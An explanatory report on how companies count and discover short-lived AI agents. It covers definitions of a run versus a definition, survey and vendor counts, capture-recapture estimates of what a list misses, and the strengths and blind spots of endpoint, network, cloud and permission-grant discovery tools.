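# Short-lived AI agents in companies: listing them, or controlling access to what they can reach

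## What is a short-lived AI agent, and what would it mean to list one?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort support requests and prepare reports. Many agents exist only while they work on a task, which may take less than a minute. Security teams usually start by listing the systems they are responsible for, but such a list is hard to maintain when agents appear and disappear this quickly. It is also unclear what each entry on the list should be.

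### What counts as an agent

If a developer asks why a test fails, a chatbot suggests possible causes, while an agent opens the files, runs the test, edits the code and runs the test again. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents on Windows computers, sets three conditions for software to count as an agent. It must reach a language model, either over the network or on the same machine; run a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a web browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, meets all three conditions, and a home-made script of a few dozen lines can too.

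Others define agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says there is no agreed definition and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Rack2Cloud's *Nobody Knows How Many AI Agents They’re Running*, a post on an infrastructure engineering blog, rates several products already in use at companies as "maybe", including a scheduled workflow that sends text to a GPT model. A team that thinks of its ticket-sorting program as "automation" will not mention it when the security department asks about agents, so two companies with identical software can report different totals.

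Much of the confusion about how many agents a company has comes from using "agent" to mean both a definition and a run. An agent definition is the lasting configuration of prompt, model, tools and permissions. A run is one execution of that configuration, from start to exit. Amazon's hosting service for agents keeps the two separate. According to AWS's *microVMs*, the service stores fixed, numbered versions of an agent's configuration and opens a new session for each conversation with a user.

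The short-lived part of an AI agent is its run. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A run can outlast a turn, because the program may stay open while the user reads the answer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured whole Claude Code sessions and found a median of one minute, with 8 minutes at the 95th percentile, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th. One minute is the lowest value its method can produce, so the true median may be lower. Both sets of figures cover a single product used mostly for programming, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of agents, such as one that watches a mailbox.

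The common term "ephemeral" is even looser. Microsoft has applied it to agents that run for a couple of weeks before someone turns them off. AWS now also offers sessions of up to fourteen days, according to InfoQ (2026), although its short-session service remains the default for brief, bursty work. It helps to know which kind of agent a speaker means, because a weekly check would find a two-week agent but almost certainly miss a one-minute one.

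### A run from start to exit

Every run needs something to start it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint 2026 guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, uses "trigger" for the conditions on which an agent acts. The trigger may be a person typing a request, a time of day, an event such as a new support ticket, or a call from another agent.

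A run on an employee's laptop is an ordinary process under that employee's account. For a run on AWS, the service creates a microVM for the session, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and file system, isolated from every other session.

A run either inherits or receives a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a program presents to gain access to a system. Agents on laptops mostly inherit theirs and work with the user's privileges, so they can generally read, change or delete whatever the employee can. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), written by employees of a vendor of agent controls, points out that if an agent uses a person's credential, investigators will find that every downstream log looks the same as if the person had acted.

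Hosted agents more often receive a credential, commonly under one of two arrangements. In the first, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can reach only that user's data. In the second, it acts under its own identity, with no user present, and its access is often much broader. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service, which issues identities to agents, handles the first arrangement with a token that names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor. This token preserves the distinction that Oswal and Cadeddu worry about losing, but only for agents that somebody has set up in the service.

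An agent's authority does not depend on how long it runs. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a security blog post, makes this point by describing the agent as the user's delegate, whether it runs for 30 seconds or 30 days. The post objects to the common habit of generating an agent's key once and leaving it in use indefinitely, and proposes a new credential for each task.

Once the agent has access, its program sends the model instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that names an action, the program parses it, and a tool performs the action. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many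 times before it returns a response. Nobody can tell from the code beforehand what the sequence of actions will be, because the model picks the tools and fills in the details as it goes.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The agent's program launches each local MCP server, the component that offers a tool to the agent, as a separate process. Canale and Soulis therefore describe a working agent as often being a tree of processes, with the main program at the root and the MCP servers, command shells and browsers beneath it. Counting the processes on that machine would give a number well above one for a single run.

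Some agents also start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the agents they start sub-agents, and warns that operators cannot always see them or the chains of delegation that lead to them. A sub-agent may have its own temporary identity. In one pattern that Microsoft documents, a coordinating agent creates an identity for a particular interaction, with permissions inherited from a template, and deletes it when the session ends.

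Finally, the run ends because the task is complete, the user interrupts it, or it hits a limit. AWS ends a microVM session after 15 minutes without activity, after eight hours at most, or sooner if the session looks unhealthy. It then destroys the microVM and wipes its memory. If a later request uses the same session ID, AWS creates a new environment.

### What disappears and what stays

When the agent exits, its process ends and its working memory and open network connections disappear. In a microVM, its temporary files disappear too. Anyone who later checks the machine for running agents will not find it.

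Much remains after a run ends, however. The agent definition is still there for the next run, and so are any scripts or automations the agent wrote. On a laptop, configuration files in the user's profile still list the agent's MCP servers, which Canale and Soulis treat as evidence of an agent even when nothing is running. Rack2Cloud adds what other systems still hold for the agent: permission to use a tool, a scheduled trigger that will fire again tomorrow, a webhook (a standing instruction to notify the agent when some event occurs), and unrevoked write access to a database. Rack2Cloud calls an agent in this state dormant, not decommissioned. Long-lived keys also keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

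Logs also remain, though they can be awkward to use. According to Microsoft, the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft's cloud, record requests from agent identities as coming from applications and requests from agents' user accounts as coming from users. An analyst has to match the entries against sign-in records to tell which came from agents. An hour after a run, a security team may therefore find it easier to learn what the agent can still do than what it did during the run.

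### Four things a list might count

An inventory is a maintained list of agents with their owners, permissions and connections. Each entry could be one of at least four things: an agent definition, a run, an identity or a credential. An identity here is the named account that a system uses to recognise an agent and that administrators attach permissions to.

An example adapted from Microsoft shows how much the totals can differ. A retailer has three agents, which handle store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. Each has its own identity, and all three share a "blueprint", a template that holds the credentials. The remaining details are invented. The retailer operates in two countries and gives the supplier agent a separate identity in each because the permissions differ. The blueprint holds one certificate, and the agents start a total of 600 times on a normal weekday.

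| What the list counts | Total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definitions | 3 | Knowing what the company has built and who maintains it |
| Identities | 4 | Reviewing permissions, or switching off one agent |
| Long-lived credentials | 1 | Knowing what to replace after a theft |
| Runs in a day | 600 | Reconstructing what happened, and when |

All four totals are correct. The smallest is arguably the most important to an attacker, since Microsoft warns that compromising a blueprint can affect every agent identity under it. The totals also change with small differences in what is counted. If the retailer counted the short-lived access tokens obtained with the certificate, its credential total could rise from one to hundreds. If it counted the runs in progress at three in the morning, the total might be zero.

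Runs are the hardest unit to list, even for companies with an unusually good view of them. Anthropic supplies the model behind many agents but has no reliable way to group the separate requests that reach its public interface into sessions. Identities are easier to list but deliberately coarse. Microsoft advises one identity per logical agent, lets any number of simultaneous copies share it, and calls it impractical to create one for every meeting or document at high volume. A directory of identities built on that advice will not show how many runs took place.

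It is still unclear whether that is the right choice. Booth and colleagues asked the industry whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still taking more, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

In practice a company will draw on several sources, and they will not match. Oswal and Cadeddu list three: code that constructs an agent, a deployment that runs one, and a credential issued to one. They see little to worry about in an agent that exists in code but was never deployed. A running program with a credential and no corresponding code is a much larger problem, and someone has to compare the lists to find it. A claim to have a "complete" inventory therefore means little until whoever makes it says what they counted, because a company could have every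 agent definition on file and no record of a single run.

### Why security teams keep inventories

The reasons for keeping an inventory predate AI. When something goes wrong, a team with a good list knows whom to call, which permissions to withdraw and what else depends on the affected system. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 systems that employees had adopted without approval. The companies phased out these systems, replaced them or took them under formal management, but they had to find them first. Practitioners seem to apply the same reasoning to agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among those it consulted that a registry has to come first. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping a trusted registry and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running.

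Short-lived software had already made this practice harder. Virtual machines were fairly easy to track because, as Rack2Cloud recounts, they came through infrastructure teams that had a request process and a tracking system. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs, were harder to track because management software such as Kubernetes starts and replaces them automatically, so a list of individual containers can be out of date within minutes. Serverless functions, which are pieces of code that a cloud provider runs on demand, were harder still. On Amazon's Lambda service, a function can run for at most 15 minutes, as Mallesh mentions in *Agentic AWS*. A workable answer in both cases was to list the container image or the function, since these last, and leave individual executions to the logs.

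That answer relied on a central platform that started every copy and held its definition. Agents often have no such platform. Business users assemble them in low-code tools, developers connect them to internal data, and software suppliers switch them on inside products the company already pays for. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that traditional discovery methods were designed to find applications, endpoints and online software accounts, not agents that appear briefly inside a code editor or a browser session.

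Security specialists disagree about what to do first. Some want to find every agent, including a former bank security chief in Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise starts with identity*, who considers it pointless to secure only 80% of them. Others would start by deciding which systems and data to protect, and then control whatever tries to reach them. Delinea, an access-control vendor, takes this view in *Don't waste time inventorying every identity; you'll fall behind*.

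## How many agents do companies run, and how many do they know about?

CrowdStrike, which sells security software for laptops and servers, says that one of its customers, an unnamed Fortune 500 company, had approved 300 agents but had 18,000 active on its endpoints. The company found the 18,000 in August 2026, when it switched on a CrowdStrike feature that detects agents. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president opened a September keynote with these figures while introducing Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the feature.

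The difference, 17,700, may not be the number of shadow agents, meaning agents in use that the organisation has not approved. CrowdStrike would not say how many of them were shadow AI, and the subtraction gives that number only if both figures count the same thing. The 18,000 included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Kiro, all commercial programming tools. If the company had approved Claude Code once and 5,000 developers had installed it, the feature might have counted 5,000 agents against a single approval. The company could plausibly have approved agents this way, since CrowdStrike lets customers permit or block them by type. The company clearly had much more agent software on its machines than entries on its approved list, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it broke the rules.

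CrowdStrike also tells investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, which it attributes to unnamed outside research. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than a typical Fortune 500 company, so the two figures must cover different things.

### What companies report about their own lists

Surveys cover more companies, but respondents can only report what they know. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the most detailed answers on inventories. About half of respondents said their organisation kept some list of its agents, with 21% reporting a real-time registry and 32% reporting records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. (The total is 102%, presumably because of rounding.) Asked where they kept the list, 60% named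 a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider, 34% an internal service registry and 17% an outside agent platform. Those answers add up to 153%, so many companies must keep agents on more than one list.

The survey, published in 2026, ran online in September and October 2025 and drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Strata has since claimed that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI cannot tell in real time what it is doing or who is responsible for it. This seems to overstate what the 21% figure shows. The remaining 79% includes companies that update their records more slowly and respondents who did not know, and a company without a registry may still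 have good logs.

A newer Alliance survey, from January 2026, asked 418 IT and security professionals about agents they had not known of. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for this survey and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems. The answers do not quite establish that, because an agent is no longer unknown once someone has found it, and a company that found one forgotten script counts the same as a company that found thousands.

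In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were confident even though they had recently found agents they hadn't known about. The two answers may be consistent, since a team that keeps finding unknown agents may have good tools for finding them. But confidence is a poor measure of how complete a list of agents is.

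### Other counts

Most of the other figures also come from companies with something to sell. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) and Jitterbit (2026) both rely on surveys of IT leaders. Enterprise DNA's *Enterprises Run 12 AI Agents on Average* gives the sample for the Salesforce survey. Nightfall AI (2026) counted the software in use at its customers. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports on scans that Snyk, a security vendor, ran on its customers' code.

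| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result | What the company behind it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, on CrowdStrike | One customer | Agents active on endpoints | 18,000 | Endpoint security |
| Salesforce | 1,050 IT leaders in nine countries | Agents in use, as respondents understood the term | Average of 12 per organisation | Agents and integration software |
| Jitterbit | Over 1,500 IT decision-makers | Agents deployed, as respondents understood the term | Average of 28 per business | Integration and automation software |
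| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | Agents deployed, by respondents' own estimate | 58% had between 1 and 100 | Identity software for agents |
| Nightfall AI | Its customers | Different agent products | 103 across all customers | Data protection |
| Virtualization Review, on Snyk | 3,044 customer accounts | Accounts with signs of agents in their code, such as an agent framework or MCP server | 1,004 (33%) | Code security |

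Differences in what gets counted probably explain most of the gap between an average of 12 and a total of 18,000. An IT leader who answers "12" is probably thinking of projects with a name and a budget, while a sensor on laptops records whatever software it recognises. The Alliance noted that its respondents' estimates reflected confusion over what an autonomous agent is.

Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The vendor found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed, and that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. It estimates that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. The gap was much larger at CrowdStrike's customer, where the approved list was less than 2% of the count.

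University researchers have produced at least one large count, but it covers public software projects, not companies' internal systems. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected records from GitHub's cloud agent platform, where developers assign programming tasks to agents. They found agent tasks in 40,565 popular public repositories, 2.18% of those they checked. No independent body appears to have counted agents across a sample of companies and compared the results with the companies' own lists.

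### Why the totals cannot be compared

Discovery tools and studies count agents in different units. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft Defender treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, and their own detector does the same. A developer who uses Claude Code on two laptops therefore counts as two agents. StepSecurity's *AI Agents*, the documentation for a tool that checks developers' machines, describes a list with one entry per product and a separate column for the number of devices, so the same developer adds at most one entry. Jellyfish Research defines an agent as a single Claude Code session, so that developer could add a dozen in a day. A company that counted the configurations stored on AWS might include every saved version, even though only one is in use, and a tool that counted processes would often find several for each run.

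Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that at companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers launched Claude Code an average of 6.45 times per machine per day and Codex 2.15 times. At those rates, a company with 1,000 developers, each using both products on one laptop, would have two agents if it counted products, 2,000 if it used Defender's unit, 8,600 a day if it counted launches, and even more if it counted processes.

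CrowdStrike has reported more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, an average of almost 90,000 instances per application. These figures cover AI applications in general, not only agents.

Even the word "session" means different things in different studies. Richards and colleagues count 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions, where each session is one execution of the agent in a fresh sandbox. They point out that other studies use "session" for a whole conversation, which is closer to what they call a task. Comparing session totals from two studies could therefore mean comparing conversations with the individual requests inside them.

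### How long runs last

The published measurements of run length are also narrow, since Anthropic's and Jellyfish Research's both describe Claude Code. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that agents now run for hours, days or even months, which shows that such long runs are possible but not that they are typical. No independent study seems to have measured run length across the different kinds of agents that companies use.

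Counting agents is difficult partly because it is unclear whether to include those that are waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents need, includes 24 hours of records from a coding agent in commercial use, with 35,037 sessions. It reports that the median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime. The rest was idle time, for example while the agent waited for a person's approval or for a sub-agent to finish. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. For a security team, the session's full lifetime is arguably a better measure than its working time, because its sandbox and stored state remain in place while it waits.

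### Estimating what a list misses

A company with two independent sources that detect agents can estimate how many it has missed, using a method called capture-recapture. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) traces the method to counts of fish in closed reservoirs and examines its use in estimating the number of victims of modern slavery, where the two sources might be police and charity records.

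Suppose that a sensor on laptops finds 400 agents, network logs reveal 300, and 100 appear in both. The sensor found 100 of the 300 agents in the network logs, or one third. If it is equally good at finding the company's other agents, then its 400 are a third of the total:

400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200

Together, the sensor and the logs have found 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 different agents, so another 600 remain unseen. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives almost the same total of 401 × 301 / 101 − 1, or about 1,194. Its usual 95% interval is roughly 1,030 to 1,360, but that only allows for chance, and the method's assumptions are a bigger worry.

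*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out four assumptions. The population must stay the same between the two counts, every member must be equally likely to appear, the sources must be independent, and entries must be matched correctly across the lists. Short-lived agents make the first assumption hard to meet. If the sensor reports on Monday's runs and the network logs cover Friday's, no run will appear in both. It makes more sense to estimate the number of things that last, such as agent definitions or combinations of user, device and agent type, and to collect both lists over the same period.

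The assumption of equal chances is probably the hardest to meet. A packaged product such as Claude Code has a known name, a standard installer and a familiar network address, so both the sensor and the network logs are likely to reveal it. A home-made script has no installer and may be invisible to both. If the company in the example also has 800 such scripts that neither source can detect, the counts are still 400, 300 and 100, and the estimate is still 1,200. But the true total is 2,000, so the company has missed 1,400 agents rather than the 600 it would infer from the estimate.

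The estimate is also too low when scripts are only harder to find. If a company has 600 packaged agents and 1,000 scripts, and each source finds half of the packaged agents and a tenth of the scripts, then each source finds 400 agents. About 160 appear in both, of which 150 are packaged, so the estimate is 400 × 400 / 160 = 1,000 when the true total is 1,600. The easy-to-find packaged agents increase the overlap, and the formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate falls. This matters in practice because, in the January survey, unknown agents most commonly emerged in internal automation and scripting environments, which 51% of respondents named.

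Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one source covers only laptops and the other mostly covers the cloud, few agents will appear in both, however well each source works. Poor matching has the same effect. Suppose the laptop sensor lists agents by device name, the network logs list them by address, and the company fails to connect half of the 100 true matches. The overlap drops to 50 and the estimate doubles to 2,400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again.

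*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a related problem, counting the actions of agents that were missing from every log. The main test replayed recorded agent sessions on a system that kept a true count, while repeatedly interrupting the components that delivered two activity logs. Theodoro combined those logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. The resulting 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. If those count as failures, the result does not show that the method met its 90% target.

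With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The test interrupted both logs at the same moments, so they tended to miss the same actions. In a separate simulation, raising losses by a fifth for actions that the end record could not show had a similar effect. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to about 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so the estimate alone would not have alerted an analyst to the problem.

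A company therefore has to judge its sources by how they detect agents. Two products that rely on similar catalogues of known software are a poor pair, even if they come from different vendors. A laptop sensor and the access logs of an important database might be better, if the company estimates only the agents that could appear in both. It could also run a few agents built in-house and check whether either source detects them. If neither does, the estimate covers packaged products at best, and the company should treat it as a minimum.

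## Where do discovery tools look, and what can each one see?

Discovery tools find unregistered agents by looking for traces the agents leave. They look in five main places: employees' machines, network traffic, cloud platforms' records, identity systems, and source code or configuration files. Many products combine several of these. Okta, for example, gets its list of agents on laptops from CrowdStrike, so comparing the two products' lists is only partly an independent check.

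### Traces on the employee's machine

Canale and Soulis sort what an agent leaves on a Windows computer into six layers of evidence:

- **Software identity:** the program's file name, location and publisher's signature.
- **Runtime structure:** its command line, parent and child processes, and environment variables.
- **Network:** its open connections and the services at the other end.
- **Installation:** records of installed programs, editor extensions and packages.
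- **Configuration:** settings folders, MCP server definitions, and variables that hold a model's address or an API key.
- **History:** Windows' own records of which programs ran, and the dates on the agent's history folders.

The runtime and network layers show what is happening now, while the other four show what is installed or what somebody used earlier. Canale and Soulis also divide agents into nine classes, which differ in the layers where a detector is likely to find them.

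| Class | Examples | Main evidence | Layers with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Identity, runtime, network, configuration, history | None |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history | None |
| AI-native code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history | None |
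| Agents inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration | None |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers | None |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history | Network |
| Frameworks and toolkits | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation | Identity, history |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Runtime, network | Identity, installation, history |
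| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration | History |

The classes overlap because Claude Code can also run as an editor extension and start its own MCP servers. The only reason Canale and Soulis have no network evidence for browsers is that they chose to ignore browser traffic, which web proxies already cover.

### Why a home-made script leaves so little

Suppose an analyst writes a few dozen lines of Python that send a question to a model, run the command it returns, and repeat. This leaves no installation record, because the analyst installed nothing. The program that Windows runs is python.exe, so the file name, signature and execution history all identify it as Python, which may be on hundreds of the company's machines.

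Canale and Soulis compared a script of this kind with Claude Code on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. The script left evidence of a connection to Anthropic's API and of a child process, the shell in which it ran commands.

Even these two traces are unreliable. A script can edit files or call web services from within its own process, without a shell. The connection helps only if the detector can match the address to a model provider, and the script may instead use a relay, a server that forwards requests under an unrelated domain name. If the model runs on the same laptop, the script needs no outside connection to reach it. Changing one environment variable is often enough to switch between these routes, although a detector that reads the variable can use it as evidence.

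Discovery tools cannot identify an agent just from the processes it starts and the connections it opens. Developers often run "npm install" to download JavaScript packages, and that command also opens encrypted connections and starts shells, as agents do. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that does exactly what an agent does but connects to a non-AI service. A rule based only on processes and connections must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. They accept that finer signals, such as the timing of a streamed answer, might separate real agents from real automation, but on a laptop it is usually easier to check which service the program connects to.

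### How products on the machine recognise agents

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software for company computers, looks for named products. Canale and Soulis cite Microsoft as saying that Defender identifies an agent when it detects the agent's process running. Microsoft lists 23 supported agents on Windows: six command-line agents, five desktop applications, three code editors, six extensions for the VS Code editor and three agents of the OpenClaw type. Defender also detects MCP servers in the supported agents' configurations.

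Each record lists the agent's name, version and process, the device and user, and when Defender first detected the agent and last updated the entry. According to Microsoft, the record also shows whether the agent automatically approves its own actions. Discovery starts automatically on devices that meet the licence and software requirements, but Microsoft doesn't say how soon a new agent should appear.

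Defender can also combine the record with the permissions of people who use the device, which helps an analyst work out what an agent could reach. One of Microsoft's sample queries links an agent to all users with credentials on its machine. On a shared computer, those users could include people who have never started the agent.

A list of products has to be updated as new products appear. When Microsoft (2026) announced discovery of local agents in May, it started with OpenClaw and said it would soon add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. Miller (2026) reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the feature was still in preview in June, and Microsoft's documentation still labels it a preview.

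Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* argues that fixed lists will always miss some agents, because a new coding agent will not be on them the day it launches. The company's product uses a language model to decide which items in a customer's software inventory are agents. This should find new agent products sooner, but it probably does little to find the analyst's script, which is not in the inventory.

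Vendors also limit what they record, for privacy and security. Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes a report that leaves out full file paths, environment variable values, command output and file contents. An investigator could use the report to learn that an agent was present, but would need other sources to find out what the agent did.

### Agents inside containers

Some developers run agents inside a container, partly to limit the damage if something goes wrong. kenhuangus describes a demonstration in *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise* in which Claude Code ran in a container on a developer's laptop, with MCP servers for GitHub and for stored memory. Security software on the laptop would typically show only Docker, the program that manages the container. TraceForce, which sells a sensor that runs inside containers, sponsored the article and gave the demonstration.

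On most Windows and Mac laptops, containers run inside a virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, so tools on the host can't see the agents inside them. Agents in WSL 2, which runs Linux inside Windows, are hidden from Windows tools for the same reason. On a Linux server, containers normally share the host's kernel, so a kernel-level sensor can observe them. *agent discover scanner*, a published tool, uses this approach on Kubernetes and can identify workloads that call AI services even without matching source code.

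The container also does not hide what the agent does elsewhere. If the agent in the demonstration changed a file on GitHub, GitHub would record the change under whatever credential the MCP server used.

### Network traffic

Firewalls and web proxies log the connections that leave a company's network. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps compares these logs with a catalogue of known applications. The catalogue lists over 31,000 applications, scored on more than 90 risk factors, according to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*. A company can upload logs for a one-time report or set up continuous reports. Microsoft has extended the product to cover model providers and MCP servers. By default, Defender cannot discover an application missing from the catalogue, although a company can add its own entries.

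This method lists services, and someone has to infer the agents from that list. If the company's approved support agent and the analyst's script both call Anthropic, they appear as the same entry. The logs also omit models that run on the laptop itself, and laptops outside the office that don't send their traffic through the company's proxy. Encrypted Client Hello, a recent internet standard, makes services even harder to identify by hiding the server name at the start of a connection. The destination address and the laptop's DNS lookups, which translate names into addresses, may still identify the service.

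### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not the size, direction or timing of its packets. Models usually stream their answers in small pieces at a pace that varies by model. Agents add their own patterns, such as a pause while a tool runs and a burst of data when the result arrives. Researchers record this traffic, label it and train a classifier to recognise the patterns.

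In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify 50 known agents from the traffic between user and agent. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means every case found and no false identifications. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that were not in the training data. The conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function. An email-writing agent that answers a casual health question leaves a much less distinctive pattern.

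A classifier's accuracy also depends on how closely its training data resembles the traffic it later classifies. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models was answering, with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each model). In a test of countermeasures, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The researchers also recorded traffic from teams of agents on ten kinds of task and identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they tested the classifier on teams that communicated differently from those it was trained on. In all these tests, the classifier chose from a fixed list of answers, and the researchers had already separated the traffic into individual interactions or runs.

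Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, come closer to a company's situation, because they recorded all the traffic of agents at work, including their use of tools. They tested 13 existing methods on a collection of 3,114 runs:

| What the method had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of five kinds of work the agent was doing | 43.1% to 72.7% correct |
| Which of 47 kinds of step it was taking, such as searching or writing code | 35.5% to 46.2% correct |
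| Whether the run was malicious | Over 90% correct for all 13 methods |

The last result is less impressive than it looks because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign, so a method that called every run benign would have been right 90.4% of the time. Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four methods detected nearly all the attacks on websites, which produce unusual traffic, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code, which looks much like ordinary programming from the outside.

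Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, found 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms, or about 1% of benign runs. The same rate would mean about 90 false alarms a day at a company with 1,000 developers, given the 8,600 daily launches estimated earlier.

In all three studies, the researchers already knew that the traffic came from a model or an agent. A company would first have to separate such traffic from everything else on its network, and these accuracy figures do not cover that step. However, a company could also use network addresses, which Pouryousef and colleagues and Li and colleagues hid from their classifiers.

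Even a perfect classifier could not identify the process or the user. Packets carry addresses and port numbers, but the record of which process opened the connection, and under whose account, stays in the laptop's operating system. Laptops behind a router or proxy may also share one address. To identify the process or user, an analyst has to match the time and address against other logs, such as those from a sensor on the laptop. That sensor could often have identified the service directly. The method also raises a privacy problem, since the same traffic patterns can reveal what an employee is asking about.

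### Cloud platforms' records

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer services for building agents, and these services store each agent's definition. A discovery tool with permission to read a company's account can therefore list the agents even when none is running.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery* describes how its tool finds agents on AWS and Azure. Once a company connects its account, the tool retrieves each agent's name, description, model, data sources and tools from the platform. On AWS it also reads the activity logs and maps which agents called which models, tools and other agents. On Azure it collects only the configuration, so a company could see that an agent exists but not whether it has run. The inventory lists each saved version of an AWS agent separately, whereas Azure agents have no versions.

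Palo Alto Networks says its dashboard may take about ten minutes to show an agent as protected after the agent first calls the company's protection service. The documentation gives no time for an agent's first appearance in the inventory.

Microsoft offers similar discovery for agents built on its own platform, Copilot Studio. *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* says the tool detects all custom agents in a customer's environment, provided the customer has the right licences and has opted in to preview features. Microsoft Defender's wider inventory also covers supported platforms from other companies. It stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so an analyst can check how the agent's settings have changed.

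These records are probably the most complete source for agents built with the platform's own agent service. They are much less useful for finding a program that calls a model directly from an ordinary virtual machine or serverless function. The platform lists the machine or function, but the entry may not show that it contains an agent. The tool also misses agents in accounts that the company has not connected. kenhuangus warns that data science teams may run agents in personal or team accounts, and office staff may build them on automation services such as Zapier under accounts the company does not manage.

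### Permission grants and keys

An agent that needs an employee's email or files often gets access through OAuth, the system behind the window that asks whether an application may use your account. If the employee agrees, the service issues the application a token and records the grant. Okta's browser plugin detects these grants in browsers the company manages. Okta also collects records of agents from platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

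An access grant usually outlasts the agent run that used it, so it is useful for finding short-lived agents. It can also reveal agents that run on another company's servers and leave nothing on the employee's laptop. But a grant only identifies an application, and a calendar tool with no AI in it might receive the same kind of grant, so someone still has to find out what the application does.

The plugin misses grants that employees make in other browsers, as well as agents that need no new grant because they use an employee's existing login or a copied key. For these agents, kenhuangus recommends comparing the agents found elsewhere with records of API keys, service accounts and stored secrets to find out whose access each agent is using. This could help with home-made scripts if the company issues the keys for its model provider, but the company will have no record of a personal key that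 the analyst pays for.

### Source code and MCP configuration

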